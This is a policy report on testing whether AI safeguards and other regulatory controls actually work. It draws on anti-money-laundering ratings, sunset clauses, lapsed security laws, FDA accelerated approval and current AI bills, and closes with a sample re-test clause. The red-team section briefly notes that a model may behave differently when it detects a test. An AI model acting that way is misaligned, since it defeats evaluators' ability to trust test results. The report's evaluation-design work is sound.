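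A budget also limits what the test can prove. If ten separate teams each spend 100 hours and none gets through, up to 26% of similar teams might still succeed within 100 hours. The test also can't show what any team would achieve in 150 hours. Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release, with testers watching black markets and social media for new methods. The developer would have to act early enough to finish a repair before the estimated risk crossed its limit.

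### Comparisons between firms, past data and incidents

To find out whether a control reduces harm, a regulator can introduce it at some firms before others, or withdraw it in stages. Suppose incidents fall from 100 to 70 at firms with the control and from 100 to 90 at firms still waiting for it. The estimated effect is 20 incidents, because 10 of the 30 would probably have disappeared anyway. But the estimate can be the same if the control only displaces attacks to other firms. If ten incidents move from firms with the control to firms without it, the first group goes from 100 to 90 and the second from 100 to 110. The control again seems to prevent 20 incidents, although the total has not changed.

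*No Country for Dirty Money* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) used a staggered comparison to study anti-money-laundering rules. FATF schedules its evaluations of countries years in advance, and countries tighten their rules mostly around the time of an evaluation. The study could therefore compare countries under evaluation with countries whose turn had not come. Evaluations increased detection of money laundering by 31% but had no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over the next four years.

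Fracassi and colleagues warn against concluding that the rules do nothing about these crimes. The crime data are poor, four years may be too short, and better detection can raise recorded crime while deterrence lowers it. An AI regulator would face the same problems with far fewer firms, so it would usually have to introduce a control at different times for different groups of customers within one company.

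A company can also run its system on past data with and without a control. Suppose a provider has records of 500 accounts confirmed to have misused its model. The identity check would have stopped 60 of them, but behaviour analysis would have stopped 50 of those 60 at the same stage. The identity check therefore stops only ten additional accounts, or 2% of the 500. This method is inexpensive and puts nobody at risk. However, the provider only confirmed the 500 cases because some control detected them, so the results overstate how well that control works. The records also can't show how attackers would react to the change.

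Incident records are the best source on coverage and displacement. For every serious incident, investigators can note which controls the attacker met, which ones failed and whether the attacker had first tried another provider. If 70 of 100 attackers used open-weight models, no improvement to customer checks on closed models would have directly stopped those 70. But the records omit attacks that a control prevented, and companies may not report the attacks that succeeded. A fall in recorded incidents after a new control is introduced could therefore mean less harm or less reporting.

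### A metric for each AI control

A suitable metric for KYC is the cost of using a false identity to get one working account with access to restricted abilities, including the cost of replacing the account after a ban. Testers would measure this at every provider, and the regulator would track the lowest figure, since criminals can choose where to apply. A rise from $20 to $2,000 would deter many petty criminals. The metric would not capture criminals who use their own names, attackers who switch to open-weight models, or any help the identity files give to the police.

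Model cards and similar reports should help readers judge a model correctly. To test whether they do, a public institute could test a model's safeguards, keep the results secret and ask readers to predict them, giving the developer's report to a random half. The report's effect would be the difference in accuracy between the two halves. If 80% of predictions were right without the report and 90% with it, about 200 readers in each half, making one prediction each, would probably be enough to detect the effect. The experiment would not measure whether readers act on what they learn, or whether the duty to publish makes a developer more careful.

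Red-team attestations are useful only if the testing behind them finds most of the serious weaknesses. To check this, a second, independent team could attack the same version of the model, and the metric would be the share of its discoveries that the first team had already reported. Suppose the first team found 12 weaknesses and the second found 10, of which the first had already reported 6. The metric is then 60%. If the first team also found about 60% of all the weaknesses, there are about 20 in total (12 ÷ 0.6). Together the teams found 16, so about four remain. This estimate is probably too low, because weaknesses that are hard for one team to spot are often hard for the other too. Both teams could also be misled if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, and the metric would miss weaknesses that appear only when customers connect the model to other software.

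### How FATF's effectiveness ratings became a ritual

Measuring whether a control works can itself become something organisations do for show. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began rating the effectiveness of countries' anti-money-laundering systems because its earlier assessments had mostly checked whether the right laws existed. It now assesses countries against 11 "immediate outcomes", which include confiscating criminal proceeds and supervising banks properly. Assessors from other countries and international bodies study a country's documents and statistics, then visit to interview officials and firms. For each outcome, they use a list of core issues to rate the country's effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low.

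The ratings depend on judgement. FATF tells assessors that the work is "not a statistical exercise", and that they should weigh the evidence in light of each country's circumstances. The country has to demonstrate that its system is effective, and if it provides no evidence, assessors must conclude that the system is not effective. The 11 outcomes sit under an overall objective of protecting the financial system and the wider economy from money laundering and terrorist financing, which FATF does not expect assessors to evaluate directly.

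Pol, a critic of FATF's method, asks in the subtitle of *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* (2018) whether it assesses outcomes or ticks boxes. In a later paper, he explains that the rules were meant to prevent serious crime and the harm it causes, but none of the measures shows whether they do. He told GRC World Forums, "We don't measure laundering, we don't measure crime". He thinks FATF uses the word "outcome" for outputs and activities. Confiscation is an example, because a country can seize more money while crime stays the same or rises.

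Levi, Reuter and Halliday, whom Pol quotes, find that the ratings bear little resemblance to what social scientists call an evaluation, which measures how far an intervention achieves its goals. Their 2019 article distinguishes four things a country can do: pass the laws, run the agencies, achieve results that would not have happened without the rules, and reach the final goal for whatever reason. FATF had concentrated on the laws. Halliday and colleagues found that assessors had no sampling plan for choosing whom to interview outside government and relied on officials of the country under review to suggest people. Those findings come mainly from the round before the ratings began, but the new method still does not compare results with what would have happened without the rules.

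Germany shows how an assessment can distort what it measures. In 2010, before the effectiveness ratings existed, assessors noted that German firms filed fewer suspicious transaction reports than British firms, but considered the reports high quality. The annual number of reports rose from 7,349 in 2008 to 24,054 in 2014, though the assessment may not have caused the whole rise. Bankers later recalled the German authorities complaining that the reports had become less useful.

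Other people then use the ratings as data. The Basel Institute on Governance's *How effective are jurisdictions at preventing money laundering* (2021) converts them into percentages, which average 30% for effectiveness and 64% for having the right laws. On prevention, North America scored 53% and sub-Saharan Africa 5%. Yet in the shell-company experiment, a customer seeking an anonymous company had to approach about 12 firms in developing countries and fewer than 8 in developed ones. The two measures could both be right, because they cover different years and the ratings cover much more than company sellers. But anyone who used the ratings to predict where a criminal could most easily buy a shell company would probably have picked the wrong places.

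FATF does not seem to have answered Pol directly, but it has defended its system. FATF (2022) credits its evaluations with raising the share of countries that had satisfactory laws from 36% in 2012 to 76%. It also admits that many countries still take a "tick box" approach. Assessors are willing to give poor ratings, and they rated 97% of the 120 countries they had assessed as only low or moderate at preventing laundering in the private sector. FATF has since tried to focus assessments on the largest risks and make them more frequent. According to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*, the current round will take six years, compared with an average of ten for earlier rounds.

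Some practitioners also defend the idea behind the ratings. *Incentivizing Effectiveness* (2024), published by ACAMS, a membership body for people who fight financial crime, reports broad agreement that governments should define the outcomes they want, as FATF does. When governments don't, supervisors check procedures, because that is easier and suits their training.

As their defenders say, the ratings reveal more than a list of laws does, and the 31% rise in detection suggests that evaluations make authorities more active. A government can learn from a low rating that its investigators rarely pursue complex cases. But a harsh rating can be inaccurate, and detection can rise without crime falling. The ratings help diagnose how institutions work, but they become a ritual when governments present them as proof that the rules reduce crime.

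An AI regulator could make the same mistake by rating developers' safeguards as "substantially effective" after interviews and a review of documents. It should ask for a comparison with the control switched off, or for the results of planted tests. ACAMS also suggests that bank examiners ask which controls a firm has found to be ineffective, and how it has stopped or changed them. That question would suit AI companies too, because a company that has never found an ineffective control probably hasn't looked for one.

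### Who should run the tests

Developers can test their own controls most easily because they have the logs, the unreleased models and the staff who understand both. But a bad result may delay a product, and a developer can repeat a test until the control passes. A control that fails 5% of the time has only about a 5% chance of passing 60 tests in a row, but a developer that runs all 60 tests 20 times has a 61% chance of at least one run with no failures. Regulators could prevent this by making developers register each test before it starts. Developers should also reward testers for breaking the safeguards, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, since testers on a flat fee may not try very hard.

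An outside auditor has no product to release, but it has an incentive to please the client so that it is hired again next year. A regulator could weaken that incentive by choosing the auditor itself and paying it from a levy on all developers. The auditor would still benefit from complicated tests that only a few firms can perform.

A public institute doesn't need developers as customers, but if the law gives it no right of access, it may soften its criticism so that companies keep cooperating. It may also be too harsh, because the public will blame it for passing a dangerous model but rarely for failing a safe one, and because alarming results may help it win funding. The best arrangement is probably for developers to test continuously and for the institute to repeat a random sample of their tests without warning, using new cases. If a developer reports that a control blocks 95% of attempts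 and the institute finds that it blocks 80%, the regulator has reason to doubt both the control and the developer's other reports.

Publishing test results can help attackers, especially if the results include a working method or name the provider with the weakest checks. EBRC planned to brief stakeholders on the weaknesses it found in DNA companies, using an anonymised report, and to contact companies that might need support. An AI institute could publish the number of trials, the testers' budget, the failures and the date, but give the method only to the developer and to others with the same weakness. It should keep its test cases secret so that developers can't tune their controls to them. Outsiders then couldn't check the work, so a second institute should have access to the cases and repeat some of the tests. The institute should also give providers a deadline for fixing a weakness and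 name them after it passes, because permanent anonymity would protect those that ignored the warning.

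## What expiry dates and required reviews have done in other fields

A law can specify what happens to a control on a set date if nobody acts. Legislatures and agencies have used four kinds of such provisions, each with a different default.

| Device | If nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | Texas state agencies, usually every 12 years |
| Review clause | The rule stays | The EU's 2006 directive on keeping telephone and internet records |
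| Time-limited order | The order ends unless an official reissues it | US cash reports near the Mexican border, for up to 180 days at a time |
| Conditional approval | The approval is meant to end unless evidence arrives | US accelerated approval of drugs |

One official can reissue an order, whereas extending a law past its sunset usually takes a vote of the whole legislature.

### Sunset reviews in Texas

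Texas has the best-documented programme of sunset reviews. Since 1977, state law has set dates on which agencies cease to exist unless the Legislature passes a bill to continue them. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the process. An agency first evaluates itself, and the commission's staff then investigate, collect comments and publish a report. After a public hearing, the commission's ten legislators and two members of the public vote on what to recommend, and the Legislature decides.

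By 2025 the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission had reviewed 603 agencies and programmes. The state had abolished 42 of them (7%) and merged 54 (9%), so the threat of abolition has mostly led to amendments. Since 2001 the Legislature has passed 80% of the commission's recommended changes to the law. An agency's work can also continue after the agency is abolished. In 2025 the Legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission expire after reviewers found it passive in critical functions, but moved the lottery to another department, with a new expiry date in 2029.

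The commission estimates that its reviews have saved or raised $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on them. This is a self-assessment, and the total averages only about $27 million a year in a state that now budgets more than $300 billion every two years.

In the 2021 and 2023 sessions, the review process eliminated 68 types of mandated licence, registration and permit held by more than 100,000 businesses and individuals, including guard dog trainers and cemetery brokers. The commission considered these fields low-risk, which is a sensible reason to stop licensing them, but the process does not require anyone to compare the harm with and without a licence. An expiry date also does not guarantee a thorough review. When the commission examined the state's alcohol laws in 2018–19, it found them largely unchanged since 1935, although sunset reviews had existed for four decades.

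Around three dozen US states passed sunset laws in the 1970s and early 1980s, and about a dozen later repealed or suspended them, partly because the reviews took so much time and money. Texas kept its law, but the deadlines have caused trouble. In 2009 the Legislature failed to pass the bill continuing the state's transport department, and the Texas Comptroller notes that it took a special session to save the agency. In 2017 nobody wanted to stop licensing doctors, but the lieutenant governor held up a bill that would have continued the Texas Medical Board, in order to force a special session on property taxes and on which toilets transgender people could use.

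### Two security laws that lapsed

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required high-risk American chemical sites to protect dangerous chemicals from theft and sabotage, and to have staff with access to them checked for terrorist links. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme. Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick Senate vote, and its legal authority expired on 28 July.

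After the programme lapsed, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran it, could no longer make sites report their chemicals or maintain their security measures, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Compliance Inspections Fact Sheet*. Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023) quotes the agency's estimate that 160 inspections and 9,000 checks for terrorist ties were being missed each month. Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals* reports that more than a third of inspections had found a security gap. At those rates, inspectors would have found over 300 gaps in the first six months of the lapse.

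By then, industry leaders were asking Congress to bring the programme back. They may have valued its protection, or feared that competitors would save money by cutting security. Congress had still not restored it two years after the lapse.

Terrorist attacks on chemical plants are so rare that a few years without one after the programme lapsed prove little about its value. The lapse also ended the inspections, which were the government's main way to find out whether sites had kept their protections.

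The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is different because it does not require companies to do anything. It shields them from some lawsuits and antitrust claims if they share technical signs of an attack with each other or the government. Its ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) reports two lapses, the first lasting six weeks and the second, shorter one falling around the start of February 2026. Congress has since relied on short extensions, and the latest runs out on 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

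The cyber information-sharing law has broad support in both parties. But Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, will not accept a long renewal unless Congress also bans officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). In November, 35 business groups asked for a ten-year extension. The House included one in its annual defence bill, but the Senate did not (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026).

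Two weeks into the first lapse, industry sources said that companies were sharing information more slowly because they now consulted lawyers first, according to Axios' *Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved* (2025). Some large security companies promised to keep sharing information as before. A year later Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share this information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining. The effect seems to have been modest, but a permanent expiry might do more damage, because these lapses were short and companies could expect a renewal.

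The approaching deadline did not produce an evaluation either. The Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that the number of participants in the government's automated sharing system fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, while the law was fully in force. In 2024 one company supplied 89% of the data in the collection open to all participants. Four days before the law expired, the inspector general recommended that CISA weigh the system's benefits against its cost of about $1 million a month. CISA agreed and expected to finish by June 2026, nine months after the expiry date.

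### When expiry is the better default

A good argument for sunset clauses is that they make a rule's supporters persuade legislators to keep it. Otherwise, a company or official who wants to remove an obsolete rule has to persuade a busy legislature to act. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* gives the example of US rules that require lorry drivers to put out warning triangles when they stop at the roadside. A driverless lorry has nobody to put them out, but when Frazier wrote, regulators had not yet approved warning lights on the lorry as a substitute, and some unions wanted to keep the triangles. Frazier adds that an expiry date can make legislators more willing to try a bold measure.

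The main argument against sunsets is that a legislature can fail to renew a rule for reasons unrelated to its value. Anyone who can block the renewal can demand concessions for allowing it, and can demand more when the rule is badly needed. Companies also have less reason to invest in complying with a rule that may soon expire. Frazier acknowledges that poorly designed sunsets create this uncertainty and that some temporary laws become permanent after a weak evaluation.

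Whether a control should expire or continue when the legislature is deadlocked depends partly on how much a wrong default would cost. Suppose a control costs $2 million a year and prevents $20 million of harm a year if it works. Letting it expire saves $2 million a year but gives up the chance of preventing the harm, so expiry is the better default only if the control has less than a 10% chance of working. If the control cost $15 million a year, expiry would be better at any chance below 75%.

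Sunsets therefore suit expensive controls with modest benefits, such as licences for guard dog trainers. They are riskier for cheap controls against very large harms, even when officials have serious doubts about the controls. A sunset could still be worthwhile there if it made a proper evaluation much more likely, but neither of the lapsed security laws is evidence that it would.

### Reviews that leave the rule in place

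A review clause avoids accidental lapses, but nothing happens to the rule if the review is late or badly done. The Treasury's overdue reviews of its cash-reporting rules are one example, and most review dates in AI laws work the same way.

Since 1980, US agencies have had to review, within ten years, any rule that significantly affects many small businesses. In 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services used software to search its regulations and found that it had never edited 85% of those created before 1990. This suggests that reviews seldom led to changes, although the ten-year requirement did not cover all of these regulations and some old rules need no editing.

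In January 2021 the department went further and published a rule under which most of its regulations would expire if it did not review them on time. Opponents sued, and the department withdrew the rule in 2022, under the next administration, before it took effect. Under the rule, the department would have had to review thousands of regulations, and patients and hospitals could have lost protections if officials missed a deadline.

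Frazier reports two very different results from federal reviews. From 2001 to 2006, nine agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations and changed very few. A later study looked at hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies up to 2014. It found that agencies revised, clarified or eliminated text in 90% of cases. Frazier infers that a large share of rules, and probably of statutes, need reform.

That inference is too strong, because the later reviews were not a random sample of rules. The Obama administration had asked agencies to choose rules that were good candidates for change, so a high rate of changes is unsurprising. GAO's study of the earlier period supports this explanation. Reviews required by statute most often ended in no change, and voluntary reviews led to action more often. Officials who start a review voluntarily usually have a change in mind, but they may carry out a required one only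 to finish the report by the deadline.

The EU has similar problems. In 2018 the European Court of Auditors found that the EU's system for evaluating laws was well managed on the whole, but that review clauses did not always make clear what the European Commission had to produce or when.

The EU's 2006 directive on data retention shows how little a required review can change. It made telecommunications companies keep records of customers' calls and internet use for between six months and two years, so that police could consult them. The Commission had to evaluate the directive by September 2010 but did not publish its evaluation until April 2011. The directive required national governments to report statistics every year, but the statistics they provided were patchy. The Commission concluded that the records were valuable to the police but that the directive needed revising. It announced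 that it would propose changes but never did, and the directive stayed in force until April 2014, when the Court of Justice struck it down for violating privacy rights.

### Cash reports near the Mexican border

Time-limited orders are easier to adjust. The US Treasury can order businesses in a particular area to report more transactions than usual, but such an order lasts at most 180 days unless the Treasury renews it. In March 2025, its FinCEN bureau issued one to find money belonging to Mexican drug cartels. Money services businesses, such as currency exchanges and money transmitters, in 30 postal codes in Texas and California had to report cash transactions of $200 or more, instead of only those above $10,000.

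FinCEN has issued a new version every six months since then. In September 2025 it raised the threshold to $1,000 and said the new order was meant partly to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses (FinCEN, 2025). The March 2026 version, *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (FinCEN, 2026), covered 12 whole counties in Arizona, Texas and New Mexico, plus 11 postal codes in California. The current version runs until 1 March 2027. As Morrison Foerster explain, it drops California and Arizona and replaces whole counties in Texas and New Mexico with lists of postal codes.

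Lawsuits explain FinCEN's withdrawal from California and Arizona better than evidence does. In July 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction against the March 2025 order in *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026). The injunction covered businesses in southern California, and the court's rulings also bind federal trial courts in Arizona. FinCEN's next order left out both states. The Institute for Justice (2026), which represented a San Diego business owner in the litigation, accused the agency of continuing only where appeals courts had not yet ruled. The institute has an interest in claiming a victory, but the timing and the choice of states fit its account.

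The change to postal codes in the other two states may make little practical difference, because the lists may include almost every address in some of the counties. FinCEN lists more than 140 codes for El Paso County alone, nearly five times as many as the original order covered in two states.

FinCEN appears to have published no evidence for its choice of area. In the order, it used the statute's wording, that "reasonable grounds" exist for the extra reports, and gave no data. In its press release, it predicted that the reports would help investigators develop leads, but did not say how many leads the three earlier versions of the order had produced. FinCEN could have compared the original 30 postal codes with their neighbours, counting the investigations that the reports started and checking whether cash businesses just outside the boundary suddenly grew.

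The legal objection also concerned the lack of public explanation. McDermott's *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* (2026) explains that the court thought the order was probably a rule, which an agency must normally publish in draft and open to comment. By calling it an order, FinCEN avoided having to answer critics before it acted. On 7 December a second appeals court, which covers Texas, upheld another block. Raw Story's *Deep-red court torches Trump's cartel crackdown over number 'plucked from thin air'* (2026) reports that the judges criticized one dollar figure most harshly.

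The six-month limit made FinCEN reconsider the details of its orders. FinCEN changed the threshold or the area at least twice in 18 months, while the ordinary threshold has never changed. But a renewal takes only a signature, so FinCEN has not had to show that the orders work, and by March 2027 they will have run for nearly two years almost without a break.

### Drugs approved before the evidence is complete

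Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign that it is likely to help, such as a shrinking tumour. Patients get promising drugs years earlier this way, but the company must normally pay for a confirmatory trial to show that the drug really helps them. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

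Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how slowly a required review can work. The FDA approved it in February 2011, mainly because of a trial of 463 women in which about 37% of those on the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. In the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, 11.0% of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on a placebo, and the babies in the Makena group were no healthier.

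| Date | Event | Years since approval |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | The FDA approves Makena | 0 |
| March 2019 | The company announces that the confirmatory trial has failed | 8 |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal | 10 |
| October 2022 | The FDA holds the hearing the company requested | 12 |
| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws the drug | 12 |

The approval slowed the trial. Once American doctors could prescribe Makena, few pregnant women wanted to risk getting a placebo, so the researchers recruited most participants in other countries, especially Russia and Ukraine. The company then argued that the results might not apply to American women. It kept earning money from the drug for another four years after the trial failed, because the FDA had to complete a long procedure to remove the drug from sale.

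Confirmatory trials often run late. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, about a third of which had at least one trial past its original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with late trials between 2018 and 2021.

Most accelerated approvals of cancer drugs end in a decision. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) had more than five years of follow-up for 46 uses of such drugs. The FDA had given 29 regular approval, ten had been taken off the label, and seven were still undecided. But only 20 of the 46 had been shown to help patients live longer or better. At least nine uses therefore gained regular approval without that evidence, mostly because the FDA accepted another indirect measure, such as the time before a tumour grew.

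Congress reformed accelerated approval at the end of 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, companies must report progress every six months, and the withdrawal procedure is faster. In principle, the EU puts more pressure on companies, because its conditional authorisations last only one year and companies must apply for each renewal. But in the first ten years the EU granted 30 of these authorisations and revoked none. The drugs may all have deserved to stay on the market, but a yearly deadline puts little pressure on companies if the regulator always renews.

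### What made a review change something

Someone has to be responsible for deciding what happens after a review or at an expiry date. The FDA took four years to remove Makena, but the decision was clearly the FDA's to make. The chemical security programme lapsed even though hundreds of legislators had voted to keep it and no official had decided to end it. The European Commission was clearly required to evaluate the data-retention directive, but not to act on what it found.

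The data for a review also have to be collected before the deadline. Makena's confirmatory trial began in 2009, before the drug was approved, and recruiting women would have been even harder if the company had waited. The cyber-sharing programme counted the pieces of information that participants exchanged, which did not measure whether it prevented any attacks. That count rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, mostly because one company joined.

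The default works best when it hurts someone who can produce the evidence or make the decision. Even a severe default can fail to put pressure on that person if the harm falls on others. A Texas agency that faces abolition has good reason to cooperate with its reviewers. Makena's manufacturer controlled the trial but profited from delay. When the cyber law lapsed, companies and government agencies suffered, while the senator who could have ended the deadlock gained bargaining power.

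Finally, someone has to pay for a test that can show whether a requirement works. Based on the Texas commission's own figures, its budget has averaged about $1.6 million a year since 1985, or very roughly $130,000 per review. That is enough for interviews, hearings and a study of an agency's records, which can reveal duplicated work or a pointless licence. It would not pay for a trial like Makena's, and only that trial showed that a plausible and widely used treatment did not work.

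## How an AI rule could require re-testing and let failed controls lapse

The AI laws of California and the EU schedule regular reviews, but neither makes keeping a control depend on whether it works. A re-test clause would do so by requiring someone to measure the control's effectiveness by a set date, and by specifying in advance what happens if the control fails or nobody tests it.

### What AI laws already provide

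The EU AI Act's *Article 112 Evaluation and Review* requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to amend the list of banned AI practices and the list of high-risk uses (Annex III). The Commission must also report on supervision and possible additions to the high-risk list by August 2028, on the Act as a whole by August 2029 and on enforcement by August 2031. The 2028 report must focus particularly on the authorities' resources, the fines they have imposed, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. None of these shows how much harm a requirement prevents. The article requires an evaluation of "impact and effectiveness" only for voluntary codes of conduct covering systems that are not high-risk.

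The schedule also favours additions, because the method that the Commission's AI Office must develop for these reviews concerns levels of risk and the inclusion of new systems. The Commission describes the method for its 2026 review in the same terms. Officials could comply fully with Article 112 without checking whether any existing requirement works. The Commission can change the high-risk list itself, but that changes only which systems the requirements cover.

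The Commission will also have at most eight months of experience with the rules for Annex III systems by the time of its 2028 report. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, those rules will now apply only from 2 December 2027.

The EU code of practice for the largest models is easier to revise because it is not part of the AI Act. The Act requires the AI Office to monitor whether the code meets its objectives and to encourage updates when appropriate, but it sets no deadline for anyone to show that a measure in the code works.

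California's SB 53 requires two yearly reviews. Each large developer must review its own safety framework and update it "as appropriate", and the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature. Section 22757.14 of the California Business and Professions Code limits the department's recommendations to three definitions that determine who has to comply, although the Governor of California (2025) announced the review as a duty to "recommend appropriate updates to the law". The department must consider, for instance, whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered, but it need not consider whether the covered companies' safeguards work. The state's register of official reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, already lists a deadline for every year up to 2039 and gives no end date.

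In Congress, the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act sets an expiry date for its ban on state AI laws but not for its safety duties. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of the draft's sponsors, says the ban would end after three years, "forcing Congress to remain engaged". In July the sponsors introduced a separate bill drawn from the draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no expiry date for either the duties or the ban. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, and it will die unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

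| Provision | Does anyone have to measure efficacy? | Who decides | What happens to a useless control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 112 | Not for mandatory controls | The Commission proposes; Parliament and the Council vote | It stays until they amend the Act |
| EU code of practice | Only a general duty to monitor the code's objectives | The AI Office, with developers and experts | It stays until a revision, but companies can comply by other means |
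| SB 53, developer's review | No | The developer | The developer may drop it, and must publish its reasons if the change is material |
| SB 53, state recommendations | No | The legislature | It stays |
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed verifiers judge whether safeguards are adequate | The Commerce Department licenses the verifiers | The duties stay |
| FRONTIER Act | The same, for the very largest developers | The Commerce Department | The verifier recommends a correction; the duties stay |

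One part of the FRONTIER Act comes close to a re-test clause. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days and a final order after 90. To renew a final order, the Secretary would have to make a new written finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". The cash-reporting orders near the Mexican border, by comparison, took only a signature to renew. But the bill's renewal requirement covers only orders restricting particular models, and it has nothing similar for the reports and audits it would require every year.

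### Where to put the duty

How easily a control can be replaced depends on where legislators put the duty. The table shows four ways to write a rule to keep criminals away from a model's strongest hacking abilities.

| Form of the duty | Example | What an update takes | The easiest way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A control named in the statute | "Check every applicant's passport" | A vote of the legislature | Do the check badly |
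| A list that a regulator can amend | "Use a check on the regulator's list" | A decision by the regulator, usually after public comment | Choose the weakest check on the list |
| A required outcome | "Keep criminals away from these abilities" | Nothing, since the company can change its method at once | Present only favourable evidence |
| Licensed verification | "Have a licensed body confirm that your safeguards are adequate" | A new method from the verifier, which the regulator may need to approve | Hire the most lenient verifier |

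A required outcome is the easiest kind of rule to update but also the easiest to evade, at least while the regulator cannot check a company's evidence. A named control is hard to skip because an inspector can see whether a company carries it out, but it is the hardest to update.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same trade-off. Specific rules give developers certainty and are cheap to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside bodies closely supervise how developers apply them, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves.

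Schuett and colleagues' advice depends on seven stated assumptions, including that regulators have limited expertise but are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Even if both are true, an official with little expertise may also fail to notice that a polished safety argument is wrong. Schuett and colleagues therefore want governments to build up regulatory capacity urgently. Each new rule may also stay in force after the evidence for it no longer holds, so regulators who move towards rules need a way to reverse that move, which a re-test clause would provide.

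Licensed verification tries to leave the testing method open while keeping expert supervision. The Foundation for American Innovation traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets objectives and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that the bill would avoid fixing one testing method in law. Trahan's office calls private verifiers "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

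According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the June draft would have required verification for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act narrows this to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate, which goes further than the compliance audits in Illinois. It would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

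The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. It would also have to do so if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would push verifiers to keep their tests current. But the government would be re-testing only the verifiers, not the duty to hire one, which would continue even if verification as a whole achieved nothing.

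The bill's standard would also make it hard to tell whether a safeguard works. It defines risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion a year and a 10% yearly chance of causing a $400 billion disaster. The expected loss is $40 billion a year, so the model would pass even if its safeguards did nothing.

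Competition between verifiers could raise or lower standards. The Foundation for American Innovation expects developers to avoid slow or incompetent verifiers, but developers may also avoid strict ones. The threat of losing a licence does little to prevent leniency when failures are rare, because a careless verifier could work for decades before a catastrophe exposed it. Victims could rarely sue a verifier, since the bill grants immunity except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The bill's best protection is a power to order extra assessments that reproduce a verifier's findings, especially if officials chose the cases at random.

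The bill has a simpler flaw. Officials would review its training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations at least every two years, but they could only raise it, so they could not extend the bill to dangerous models trained with less compute.

Virginia has taken a more cautious approach to licensed verification. VPAP's *SB384* (2026) describes a bill that would have let verifiers apply for state licences. According to the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), the legislature instead ordered a feasibility study. The study must consider whether "identifiable and measurable metrics" of risk exist and how people currently assess whether required safeguards work. Asking these questions first is sensible, because the state might otherwise license verifiers to do work that nobody knows how to do. The report was due on 1 November 2026, but does not appear to be public yet.

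Combining these forms would probably work best. The statute would state the required outcome and contain the re-test clause, and the regulator would keep a list of specific controls that count as compliance. Companies would know which controls satisfy the rule, and the regulator could remove a failed control without waiting for a legislative vote.

### A model re-test clause

The clause below is an illustration and does not come from any law or bill. The periods would vary with the control.

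1. This rule requires a named control in order to reduce a named harm.
2. Before the first test, the regulator must publish a metric and a minimum result. It may not change either during a test.
3. A public institute must test the control every 12 months, using cases that the companies have not seen. A levy on the companies, in proportion to their revenue, pays for the tests.
4. If the control falls below the minimum, the companies have six months to repair it. The institute then tests it again with new cases.
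5. If the control fails again, the duty ends. Where the harm is catastrophic, the duty continues until a replacement takes effect, but for no more than 12 months.
6. A company may use a different control as soon as the institute finds that it does better on the same metric.
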